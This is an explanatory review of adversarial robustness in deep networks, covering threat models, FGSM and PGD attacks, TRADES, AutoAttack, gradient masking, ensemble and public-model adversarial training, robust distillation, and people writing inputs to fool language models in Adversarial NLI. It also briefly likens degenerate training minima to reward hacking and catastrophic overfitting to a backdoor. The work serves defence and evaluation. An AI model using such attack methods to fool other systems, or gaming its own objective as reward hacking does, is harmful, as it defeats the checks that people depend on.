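# Training data and the robustness of deep networks: adversarial examples from other models, dataset preprocessing, and scale

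## What robustness means and how it is trained and measured

A deep network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "ship", through many layers of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, an optimiser works through labelled examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that grows as the network's answers get worse. Researchers usually judge the trained network by its clean accuracy, the share of correct answers on unmodified test inputs from outside the training set. A network can have high clean accuracy and still fail on modified inputs that a person could hardly tell apart from the originals. Robustness is the property of staying accurate when inputs change. Much of the work on robustness changes the training data by adding hard examples, cleaning or transforming existing ones, or collecting and generating many more.

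Robustness can refer to three different properties. Robustness to worst-case perturbations concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered, within stated limits, to make the network err. Robustness to common corruptions concerns damage that isn't meant to fool the network, such as blur, sensor noise or heavy image compression. Robustness to distribution shift concerns a change in the source of the data, as when a classifier trained on scans from one hospital has to read scans from another.

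A gain in one kind of robustness need not carry over to the others. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) tested this in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* using MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. They trained networks on digits with random noise added to every pixel, then attacked them with worst-case perturbations of the same maximum size. The networks got 86.2% or 90.4% of the attacked digits wrong, depending on the type of noise, about the same as the 89.4% error of a network with no defence. Training on adversarial examples reduced the error to 17.9%. But adversarial training does not guarantee robustness to other kinds of change. Blur can change the pixels along an edge far more than the perturbations normally used in adversarial training, and a scan from a new hospital is not a small modification of any old scan. The 2020 paper *RobustBench*, which introduced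 a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, accordingly treats common corruptions as a separate task from worst-case perturbations.

### Threat models and a worked example

A claim of worst-case robustness needs a threat model, which specifies what an attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. Most image research uses the ℓ∞ threat model, in which the attacker may change every pixel value, but none by more than a budget ε. In symbols, the attacker may replace an image x with any valid image x + δ for which ‖δ‖∞, the largest change to any pixel value, is at most ε.

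The standard test case is CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour images in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour channels, which makes 3,072 whole numbers from 0 to 255. The usual budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each number by at most 8, about 3% of the range. Experiments on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, often use 4/255. Other threat models limit the ℓ2 norm, the overall length of the perturbation, so an attacker can make large changes to a few pixels. Robust accuracy, the share of correct answers after a specified attack, therefore means little unless the budget and the norm are known.

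A linear classifier shows how small changes to an input can add up to a wrong answer. Suppose the classifier has weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) and labels an input x positive when the score w·x is above zero. The input x = (0.5, 0.2, 0.4), whose true label is positive, scores 1.0 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.0, so it is classified correctly. An attacker who can change each value by at most ε = 0.3 does the most damage by lowering the values with positive weights and raising the value with the negative weight, which gives (0.2, 0.5, 0.1). Each change lowers the score by 0.3 times the absolute value of its weight, so the score falls by ε‖w‖₁ = 0.3 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.05, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The new score is −0.05, and the classifier labels the input negative.

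Random noise would rarely have made the score negative. If each value moves up or down by 0.3 at random, there are eight equally likely combinations, only one of which makes the score negative, and the average change is zero. For the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image, the chance of drawing the worst combination is negligible. Yet the change in the score from that combination grows with the number of inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues calculated it as εmn for n inputs whose weights have average size m, when each input changes by ε. They concluded that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models, not because they are extremely nonlinear, as had been suspected. Training on noise did little for their digit classifiers because random noise so rarely comes close to the worst combination.

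### Adversarial training

Adversarial training puts the attacker inside the training loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its goal as a problem with two nested parts:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, f_θ for the network, L for the loss, y for the correct label and E for the average over the data. The inner maximization looks for the perturbation δ that raises the current network's loss most, and the outer minimization looks for weights that keep the loss low under that perturbation. If the loss is small at the true inner maximum, no perturbation within the budget can do much harm. Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a deep network of realistic size, so training relies on an approximate search.

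The cheapest search is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It runs the image through the network, computes the loss, and works backwards to find the gradient, which tells for each pixel value whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. It then moves every value by the full budget in the harmful direction:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f_θ(x), y))

This gives exactly the worst perturbation for the linear classifier above, but only a guess for a deep network, because the gradient can change as the input moves.

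Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and corrects its course after each one:

1. Choose a random perturbation δ within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image at x + δ.
3. Move every pixel value by a step size α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Pull back any value that has moved more than ε from the original, and keep all values within the valid range. This is the projection.
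5. Return to step 2 until the planned number of steps is complete.

A common setting on CIFAR-10 is ten steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255. The ten steps add up to 20/255, enough for a pixel to cross the whole permitted range of 16/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) also used this setting in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

For each batch of training images, the procedure runs this attack against the current network and then updates the weights on the perturbed images with their original labels. By Danskin's theorem, under smoothness conditions, a gradient descent step computed at the worst perturbation also lowers the outer objective. Deep networks do not strictly meet these conditions, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but Mądry and colleagues saw the adversarial loss fall steadily in practice. They also checked whether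 PGD was missing much worse perturbations by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses were close together, with no outliers, so they conjectured that a network robust to PGD would resist any attack that relies only on gradients. At larger budgets, networks trained on FGSM examples instead overfitted to that narrow set of perturbations and had no robustness to PGD.

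Many of these experiments use a WideResNet, an image network with shortcut connections around its layers. The two numbers in a WideResNet's name give its depth and width. WideResNet-28-4 has about 6 million weights, and WideResNet-82-16 has about 316 million.

A widely used alternative to the Mądry objective treats accuracy and stability as separate terms. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divided robust error into natural error, the inputs that a network already gets wrong without an attack, and boundary error, the inputs that it gets right but that lie within ε of a point where its answer changes. Their method, TRADES, minimises the average over the data of

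L(f_θ(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of KL(f_θ(x) ‖ f_θ(x + δ))

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second penalizes the largest gap an attack can create between the network's predictions for the clean and perturbed images. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and equals zero when they agree. The original paper wrote the weight as 1/λ, while later work such as *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) uses the form with β and KL.

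The weight β sets the balance between the two terms. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. The search for δ has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the image, because the gap between two identical predictions is zero and so is its gradient. The second term does not use the label y, so unlabelled images can contribute to it.

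### Why weak tests mislead

An attack that fails does not prove that no adversarial example exists. Every robust accuracy measured this way is an upper bound on the true figure, and a poor attack gives a flattering bound. What the attacker knows matters as much as the number of steps. In a white-box attack the attacker has full knowledge of the network and computes gradients through it. In a transferred attack, the attacker builds the adversarial example against one network and uses it on another. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues shows how far the choice of test can move the result with the budget fixed at 8/255:

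| Attack | Network that supplied the gradients | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | The network itself (white-box) | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The network itself (white-box) | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The network itself (white-box) | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A separately trained copy (transferred) | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A copy trained only on clean images (transferred) | 86.0% |

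The 20-step white-box attack finds errors on more than half of the test images, but the last test alone would suggest that attacks have little effect.

Even white-box PGD can greatly overestimate a network's robustness. Multiplying all of a classifier's raw class scores by the same large number changes none of its decisions, but it can push the probability of the correct class so close to 1 that the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss rounds to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow. This is one form of gradient masking, in which gradients become useless to an attack although adversarial examples still exist. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found a published CIFAR-10 network with 81.3% clean accuracy on which a strong gradient attack using that loss only lowered its accuracy to 79.7%. Other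 attacks lowered it to about 40%. Dividing the scores by a constant before running PGD also gave a much more accurate estimate.

AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each new defence. Two of them are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. They start with steps of 2ε, halve the step when fewer than three quarters of recent moves have raised the loss or when progress has stalled, and resume from the best point so far. One version uses the cross-entropy loss. The other uses a loss that divides the gap between the scores of the correct class and a rival class by a second gap between scores, so rescaling the scores doesn't change it. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and tries random changes for up to 5,000 queries. An image counts towards robust accuracy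 only if all four attacks fail on it.

Using a variety of attacks matters because each can miss adversarial examples that another finds. On one network, FAB found none and left accuracy at its clean level of 79.3%, while Square Attack cut it to 20.4%. On another, the cross-entropy version of PGD left accuracy at 89.5%, while the version unaffected by rescaling cut it to 0%.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from recent papers, none of which had a random component. In all but one case, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The gap was more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. One CIFAR-10 defence fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.9%. The exception differed by 0.03 points, and its original test had used 180 restarts of PGD. The network of Mądry and colleagues had a comparatively small drop, from 47.0% to 44.0%. Their conjecture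 about gradient attacks was therefore fairly accurate for their own network, but it gave little reason to trust PGD results on others. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack only as a minimum test.

The RobustBench leaderboard applies AutoAttack to every submission and lists clean accuracy, robust accuracy, network type and any extra training data. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which researchers design against one specific defence, and records the best known result next to the AutoAttack one. The ranking can depend on which result is used. In an April 2026 copy of the table, one entry has 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack but 73.10% under the best known attack, which puts it behind a network with 73.71% on both. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as the most widely used standard benchmark in the field, but points out that it lists no ordinary networks for comparison.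 Readers therefore need a baseline from elsewhere to see how much clean accuracy a robust network loses.

### Fewer steps and less compute

Claims that a technique speeds up training need the same care, because "faster convergence" can mean reaching a stated accuracy in fewer training iterations (weight updates) or with less total compute, usually counted in FLOPs (basic arithmetic operations). The two measures agree when every iteration uses the same amount of compute, which is not the case in adversarial training.

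Bartoldson and colleagues calculated the compute for a training iteration with ten-step PGD and the TRADES loss, using one forward pass through the network as the unit. An ordinary training iteration takes about three units, one to compute the prediction and about two to work out how to change the weights. Each PGD step takes a forward pass and a backward pass to the image, so ten steps take 20 units. A prediction on the clean image adds one. The TRADES loss covers both the clean and the perturbed image, so it adds two more forward passes and a backward pass of about four units. The total is about 27 units, nine times as much as an ordinary iteration.

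A method that needed half as many of these iterations as ordinary training would still use about four and a half times the compute. The obvious way to reduce this is to use a simpler attack. By the same count, an iteration that trains only on FGSM examples uses about five units of compute, two for the attack and three for the update, which is less than twice the ordinary amount. This is why single-step attacks have remained appealing despite the overfitting that Mądry and colleagues saw.

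The stated accuracy also has to be the relevant one. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained their digit classifier adversarially, its error on clean validation images levelled off while its error on adversarial ones was still changing. They switched to the adversarial error to decide when to stop, because relying on clean accuracy alone would have led them to stop too early.

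## Training on adversarial examples crafted against other networks

Single-step adversarial training takes little compute, but its training loss can be low even when the network is not robust. The attack uses gradients from the network being trained, so training can lower the loss on attacked images either by making the network robust or by making its gradients a poor guide for the attack. One remedy is to compute adversarial examples against other networks whose weights stay fixed, because training then cannot weaken the attack.

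### How single-step training can weaken the attack

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio brought single-step adversarial training to ImageNet in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2017). They trained Inception v3, an image classifier, with a budget of up to 16/256, about 6% of the pixel range. Their attack, Step-LL, is a variant of FGSM. It moves an image towards y_LL, the class to which the network gives the lowest probability:

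x_adv = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f_θ(x), y_LL))

The trained network resisted single-step attacks but not multi-step ones. Multi-step adversarial examples rarely transferred between networks, so Kurakin and colleagues concluded that the network should also resist attackers without access to its weights.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found otherwise. They pointed out that a sufficiently flexible network can reach a very low single-step training loss in two quite different states. In one state the network is robust, because no perturbation within the budget raises the loss much:

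L(f_θ(x_FGSM), y) ≈ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ≈ 0

In the other state, harmful perturbations exist but a single gradient does not lead to them:

L(f_θ(x_FGSM), y) ≪ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)

Tramèr and colleagues called this second state a degenerate minimum. They compared it to reward hacking, in which an AI agent scores well on its formal objective through behaviour its designer did not want.

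A one-pixel image shows how this can happen. Suppose the loss is 0.10 at the original image. Raising the pixel value by 0.01 reduces the loss to 0.08, but raising it by 0.3 increases the loss to 3.0. Lowering the value by 0.3 increases the loss only to 0.15. FGSM uses the slope at the original image, where lowering the value increases the loss, so it lowers the value by the full 0.3 and misses the far more damaging perturbation in the opposite direction.

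Several measurements suggested that the adversarially trained Inception v3 was in this degenerate state. On 1,000 test images, Tramèr and colleagues compared the loss from Step-LL with that from a multi-step attack, which they used as a stand-in for the unknown maximum. Step-LL reached 19% of the multi-step loss on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. The cosine similarity between the two attacks' perturbations, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, also fell from 0.13 on the ordinary network to 0.02 on the adversarially trained one. The gradients were larger on average in the adversarially trained network (0.17) than in the ordinary one (0.10), so they had not vanished. The loss curved sharply close to the images, so its slope there was a poor predictor of its shape further away.

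The adversarially trained network had an error rate of 22.0% on clean images and 26.6% under Step-LL, a simple white-box attack. When the same attack was computed on an ordinary Inception v4 and then transferred, the error rate was 36.3%. The network was therefore more vulnerable to an attack that didn't require access to its weights. On an ordinary Inception v3, by contrast, the white-box attack was much stronger, with an error rate of 69.6% compared with 43.8% for the transferred attack.

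The other attack takes a random step of half the budget, then computes its single gradient. In the one-pixel example, a random step upwards would carry the attack past the dip, to where the slope points the right way. Adding the random step raised the white-box error from 26.6% to 64.8%. An attack that computed two gradients and took no random step reached only 58.3%, so the gradient at the original image was a worse first step than a random direction.

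Experiments on the MNIST digits gave similar results for most networks. A fully connected network that stayed close to linear during training was a partial exception. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so it cannot have this kind of curvature.

These misleading gradients are a form of gradient masking, as are the vanishing gradients of the rescaled classifier that Croce and Hein tested. Gradient masking has repeatedly misled researchers. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) recounts that several defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine learning conference, were found to depend on it shortly after the acceptance decisions.

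### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training can also fail suddenly, which is called catastrophic overfitting. *SORA* (2026) describes how accuracy under PGD can drop to 0% within a few epochs (passes through the training data) while accuracy under FGSM rises rapidly. Anyone who monitored only FGSM accuracy would mistake this collapse for an improvement. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) distinguishes catastrophic overfitting from robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test data declines gradually.

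*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a few "abnormal" adversarial examples appear before the collapse, which can give an earlier warning. The attack is supposed to raise the loss, but it lowers the loss on these examples. In the one-pixel example, this would happen if lowering the value by 0.3 reduced the loss to 0.05. In the paper's experiments, adding a penalty that discourages these examples prevented the collapse with negligible extra compute.

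Another common remedy is to start FGSM from a random point within the budget, which Wong and colleagues showed in 2020 can prevent the collapse. Other methods adjust the step size during training, sometimes separately for each image. A random step does not always help, though. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network on their own randomised single-step attack, and it reached over 90% accuracy against that attack but only 18.0% against 20-step PGD.

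Researchers still disagree about why the collapse happens. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares it to a backdoor, a hidden response that a network gives whenever a trigger pattern appears in its input. On this view, the network overfits to the perturbation as if it were a trigger. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) looks for the cause in the weights instead.

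### Ensemble adversarial training

Tramèr and colleagues proposed to separate the attack from the network in training. Their method, ensemble adversarial training, works as follows:

1. Take a few networks that already perform the same task and freeze their weights.
2. For each batch of training images, choose a source network at random from the frozen networks and the network in training.
3. Compute Step-LL adversarial examples against that source for half of the images in the batch, and replace the originals with them.
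4. Update the weights of the network in training on the mixed batch, using the correct labels.

The researchers trained one version of Inception v3 with two frozen sources, an ordinary Inception v3 and a 50-layer ResNet, the narrower design on which WideResNet is based. A second version added Inception ResNet v2, a larger network that combines both designs, as a third source. They also trained an Inception ResNet v2 with two frozen sources.

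Weight updates to the network in training cannot weaken adversarial examples crafted against a frozen network, because they don't change the frozen network's gradients. The network in training can lower its loss on these examples only by classifying them correctly. But the method depends on transfer, because perturbations that do little harm to the network in training are a poor substitute for worst-case ones.

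The linear classifier from the previous section shows how a perturbation crafted against another model can be weaker than the worst case. Its weights are (2, −1, 0.5), and the input (0.5, 0.2, 0.4) has a score of 1.0. With a budget of 0.3, the worst perturbation lowers the score by 1.05 and changes the answer. Suppose instead that the perturbation comes from a source classifier whose weights have the signs (+, −, −). The attack on the source lowers the first value and raises the other two, which gives (0.2, 0.5, 0.7). The first two changes lower the target classifier's score by 0.6 and 0.3, but the third raises it by 0.15. The score drops from 1.0 to 0.25, and the answer stays correct.

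For linear classifiers, the damage is the sum of the absolute target weights whose signs match the source's, minus the sum of those whose signs do not, all multiplied by ε. Here that is 0.3 × (3 − 0.5) = 0.75. The target still classifies the input correctly after the transferred attack, but it misclassifies (0.2, 0.5, 0.1), which is within the same budget. Training on the transferred example alone would never include that input.

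### What the theory promises

Tramèr and colleagues supported the method with a result from domain adaptation, the study of models that learn from one data source and then face another. They treated the examples from each frozen network as one data source, and the examples from an unknown future attacker as the new one. In simplified form, with probability at least 1 − p, every network in the chosen family satisfies

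|R_train − R_future| ≤ disc + 2C_N + O(√(ln(1/p)/N))

R_train is the average loss on N adversarial training examples, and R_future is the expected loss on the future attacker's examples. C_N, the Rademacher complexity, measures how easily networks in this family can fit random labels. Both C_N and the last term, which is known up to a constant factor, shrink as N grows.

The discrepancy, disc, measures how different the future attack is from the training attacks. For each training attack, one pair of networks has the largest change in its rate of agreement between that attack and the future one. The discrepancy is the average of these largest changes. It is small if the attacks rank networks by robustness in much the same way.

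So a network that does well on the training attacks will also do well on a future attack that is similar to them, given enough data. The theorem does not require the future attacker to stay within the ℓ∞ budget. But nobody can calculate the discrepancy for an attack that doesn't exist yet, and a white-box attack on the finished network may be very different from attacks on the frozen sources. C_N can also be so large for a big network that the bound allows any error rate. Tramèr and colleagues did not expect strong formal guarantees to be achievable for ImageNet and relied on experiments there.

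### Results on ImageNet

Tramèr and colleagues crafted the test attacks on Inception v4 and two ResNets, none of which had been used in training. They ran five attacks on each network and on all three together, for a total of 20 transferred attacks. The table below gives the top-1 error in percent, with attacks at a budget of 16/256. The last column is the error under the most damaging of the 20 attacks. This measure is more lenient than AutoAttack's, which counts an image as an error if any of its attacks succeeds on that image.

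| Network | Source of adversarial training examples | Clean error | White-box Step-LL error | Worst transferred error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | None | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3 | Itself | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3 | Itself and two frozen networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3 | Itself and three frozen networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | None | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
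| Inception ResNet v2 | Itself | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Itself and two frozen networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

For Inception ResNet v2, the frozen sources cut the worst transferred error from 34.5% to 27.0% and raised clean error by only 0.4 points. For Inception v3, adding a third frozen source lowered the transferred error by only 0.6 points, while the white-box error rose by 13.3 points because fewer batches contained examples from the network itself. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit came from separating the attack from the network being trained, and little from more varied examples.

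Gradient masking also decreased. On the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2, Step-LL produced 14% of the loss that a multi-step attack did, compared with 8% on the version trained only on adversarial examples crafted against itself. But stronger white-box attacks, including multi-step ones, still succeeded about as often as on the earlier adversarially trained Inception v3.

A public competition in 2017 showed that a defense with high average accuracy can still fail against particular attacks. The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 won the first round among 70 entries, with 95.3% average accuracy over all submitted attacks on an easy set of images. Its developers then released it, and most final entries built on it. The overall winner also averaged 95.3%, but the most effective attack cut its accuracy to 11.8%. The highest worst-case accuracy was 53.6%, from an entry that randomly altered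 each image before passing it to the released network.

The gain in robustness required more training. Inception v3 needed 187 epochs with its own examples and 280 with the ensemble, or about 1.5 times as many images. Because each machine also handled batches of 16 images instead of 32, the number of weight updates tripled, from 150,000 to 450,000. Inception ResNet v2 took 175 epochs, compared with about 160 for a baseline.

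Each batch can take less compute, however, because the frozen networks' gradients never change and can be computed in advance. With two frozen sources, only one batch in three needs new attack gradients. Counting forward and backward passes as in the previous section, an update takes about 4 units with self-generated examples and 3.3 with stored gradients. The ensemble would still use about a quarter more compute over the whole run, not counting the compute needed to prepare the gradients. Tramèr and colleagues did not store the gradients, and they had to reduce the batch size to fit all the networks in memory.

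### A later version that uses only public models

Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PubDef*, took the idea further by training only on clean images and transferred examples. They assumed an attacker who could download public models and transfer attacks from them, but could not train a new model or send many queries to the target. They sorted public models into four groups by training method: ordinary training, adversarial training under the ℓ∞ norm, adversarial training under the ℓ2 norm, and training against common corruptions. To generate the transferred examples, they used PGD on one model from each group, or on three models when no suitable ℓ2 model was available.

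The test covered 264 attacks, made by running 11 attack algorithms on 24 public models. The table's baseline is the most robust network of the same architecture that the researchers found on RobustBench.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, undefended | Clean accuracy, white-box adversarial training | Clean accuracy, PubDef | Worst transferred accuracy, white-box adversarial training | Worst transferred accuracy, PubDef |
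|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3% | 85.3% | 96.1% | 68.8% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5% | 68.8% | 76.2% | 32.8% | 50.8% |
| ImageNet | 80.4% | 63.0% | 78.6% | 36.2% | 63.0% |

PubDef was better on both measures for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes) and ImageNet. Most of the test attacks had not appeared in training, yet on CIFAR-10 accuracy was only 1.7 percentage points lower against the most effective of them than against the training attacks. On ImageNet it was 7.6 points lower.

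The choice of source models mattered more than their number. Leaving out the ℓ2 model lowered robust accuracy by 28.5 points, and leaving out the corruption-trained one lowered it by 31.7 points. Using 8, 12 or all 24 public models instead of four raised robust accuracy by only about one point and lowered clean accuracy by a similar amount.

PubDef can also save time. Sitawarin and colleagues estimated its training time as 16T + 0.2NT, where N is the number of epochs and T is the time for one epoch of white-box adversarial training. The 16T is the time needed to generate the adversarial examples, which can be stored and reused for any number of later training runs. For 50 epochs, PubDef takes 26T, compared with 50T for white-box adversarial training. By the same formula, a single run of fewer than 20 epochs would save no time.

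This protection fails against attackers who know the network's weights or can query it many times. White-box PGD cut PubDef's accuracy to 0%. On CIFAR-10, an attack that used 1,000 queries and no gradients left it with 8.8% accuracy, compared with 67.3% for the network trained on white-box adversarial examples. Adding random noise as a separate defence against queries raised PubDef's accuracy under this attack to 79.8% but lowered its clean accuracy to 88.9%. The method therefore suits a service that can keep its weights secret and limit queries.

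### Fixed against recomputed examples

Stored adversarial examples do not adapt as the network's weak points change during training. Rivas and Frank (2026) isolated this problem with a control experiment in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*. They used Adult Income, a dataset of 45,222 census records, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The attack could change six numerical fields, such as age and weekly working hours, by up to 0.3 standard deviations each.

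The experiments compared two ways of training two small models, logistic regression (a linear classifier) and a network with one hidden layer of 64 units. The first method used a fixed dataset containing the clean records and ten PGD copies of them, made against a frozen, ordinarily trained model. The second recomputed PGD examples against the current model throughout training. The final test used a new white-box PGD attack on each model.

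Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two income groups, so random guessing scores 50%. Attack success is the share of initially correct answers that the attack turned into errors.

| Model | Training examples | Balanced accuracy, clean | Balanced accuracy, attacked | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Clean only | 76.5% | 64.1% | 14.3% |
| Logistic regression | Clean and fixed adversarial | 69.6% | 29.6% | 46.8% |
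| Logistic regression | Recomputed adversarial | 74.0% | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Small network | Clean only | 78.3% | 62.8% | 18.6% |
| Small network | Clean and fixed adversarial | 78.6% | 4.5% | 93.6% |
| Small network | Recomputed adversarial | 77.5% | 74.2% | 3.3% |

Training on the fixed examples made both models much easier to attack than training on clean data alone, and the small network's accuracy on clean data did not reveal this. Rivas and Frank did not establish the cause. One possibility is that the perturbations revealed the labels. An attack on a frozen linear model shifts all high-income records in one direction and all low-income records in the opposite direction. A new model trained on many of these shifted copies could learn to predict the label from the direction of the shift, and a new attack could then exploit this.

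The result comes from small models trained on tabular data with one frozen source model, and Rivas and Frank did not keep the scores of individual runs for the fixed dataset. It is consistent with PubDef's 0% accuracy under white-box PGD, and it does not contradict the gains of ensemble adversarial training or PubDef, which were against transferred attacks. For protection against an attacker who knows the weights, the evidence favours recomputing the examples during training, although some methods that need less computation reuse a network's own recent examples.

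### Robust distillation

Another network can supply labels instead of perturbations. In distillation, a student network learns to match a teacher network's probabilities, called soft labels, such as 70% cat and 20% dog, instead of the single label "cat". Adversarial distillation uses a robust teacher and computes the perturbations against the current student, so they adapt as the student changes. This method still requires the extra computation for the attack, and a robust teacher must already be available.

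For two classes, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, wrote the loss on one example in a form equivalent to

q · ℓ(z) + (1 − q) · ℓ(−z), where ℓ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z))

Here q is the teacher's probability for the correct class, and z is the student's score for that class on the attacked input. The loss is lowest when the student's probability equals q. If q = 1, this is ordinary adversarial training, and the loss keeps falling as z rises. If q = 0.99, the best z is about 4.6. If q = 0.5, the best z is zero, so making the student confident about that example does not lower the loss.

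The most robust teacher can produce a weak student. A common explanation is that a small student lacks the capacity to imitate a large teacher. The difference in capacity cannot be the whole explanation, because *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) found no consistent trend when it sorted the results by teacher architecture.

Lee and Chung traced the problem to particular training images. They trained 60 networks of each student architecture on CIFAR-10, using six training methods and ten random starting points per method. All 60 networks failed on some images, even when robust accuracy on test data was at its highest during training. MobileNet-V2, a small network, had 8,979 such images, while the much larger WideResNet-34-10 had only 1,559. Because the number depended so strongly on the network, faulty images could not account for most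 of these failures.

A student cannot find a robust pattern in these images, so a confident teacher leads it to memorise their noise. Lee and Chung proved that this can happen in a simplified two-layer network that cannot represent one of two robust features. Even a few examples that depended on the missing feature could ruin robust accuracy on other examples, with either ordinary adversarial training or a confident teacher. A teacher that remained uncertain about those few examples prevented memorisation past the point when it would otherwise have occurred.

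Experiments on CIFAR-10 supported the explanation. When Lee and Chung replaced up to 20% of the learnable training images with unlearnable ones, robust test accuracy fell under ordinary adversarial training and under a confident teacher, but stayed about the same under an uncertain teacher. They also compared two teachers across five distillation methods. On the unlearnable images, the two teachers had an average entropy, a measure of uncertainty, of 0.059 and 1.882.

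| Average over five distillation methods | Confident teacher | Uncertain teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Student's clean accuracy | 84.3% | 85.1% |
| Student's accuracy under AutoAttack | 40.7% | 50.6% |
| Fall in robust accuracy from its peak to the end of training | 7.2 points | 0.5 points |

The two teachers also differed in size and training method, so this comparison alone does not prove that uncertainty made the difference. Lee and Chung therefore tested a wider collection of public robust models. Teachers with higher entropy on the unlearnable images tended to have more robust students, while the teacher's own accuracy under AutoAttack correlated negatively with the student's. For this test, one adversarially trained reference network, rather than 60 networks, was enough to identify a usable set of unlearnable images. The researchers could then measure each candidate teacher's entropy on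 that set before training a student.

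## Hard examples for language models, written by people or other models

The attacks on images and census records add small amounts to numbers. An attacker can't do this to text, because a language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. There is no token 1% of the way from "safe" to "risky". Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, sort the available changes by level: single characters, words (such as a swapped synonym) and sentences (such as an added distracting phrase).

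An attacker therefore has to search through discrete token replacements. For a text of 50 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000, there are about 1.5 million ways to replace one token and more than a trillion ways to replace two. The attacker can narrow the search by using a gradient to estimate which replacements would do the most damage, but still has to run the model on the candidates to check.

A small change to a text can also make its original label wrong. Changing every pixel in a picture of a ship by at most 8/255 still leaves a picture of a ship, but adding "not" to "The drug is safe" reverses its meaning. A model trained on the new sentence with the old label would learn the wrong answer. Creating hard text examples therefore requires checking the labels as well as finding changes that fool the model, and people can do both.

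### Questions written to fool a model

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, paid people to write examples for natural language inference. In this task, a model reads a passage and a second statement, the hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Each round of data collection had four steps:

1. A writer receives a passage and one of the three labels, and writes a hypothesis that fits the label.
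2. The model predicts a label, and the writer sees the probabilities. If the model is right, the writer tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones.
3. Two other people check each hypothesis that fooled the model. A third breaks any tie.
4. The researchers train a stronger model on the new examples and existing data, then start the next round against it.

One passage described a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. The writer's hypothesis was that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. The passage supports this, but the model answered "neither".

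The first round used BERT, an early language model, as the target. Later rounds used several copies of a stronger model, RoBERTa, and picked one at random for each turn so that writers could not exploit the quirks of a single copy. The three rounds produced 162,865 training examples, including hypotheses that the model had labelled correctly, which nobody else checked. Verified model errors fell from 18.3% of hypotheses in the first round to 8.1% in the second, and the median time to produce one rose from 125 to 189 seconds. The third round added passages from news, fiction and other sources, and the error rate was 8.6%.

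The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy with and without the new data. SNLI and MNLI are ordinary test sets for the same task, and random guessing scores about 33%.

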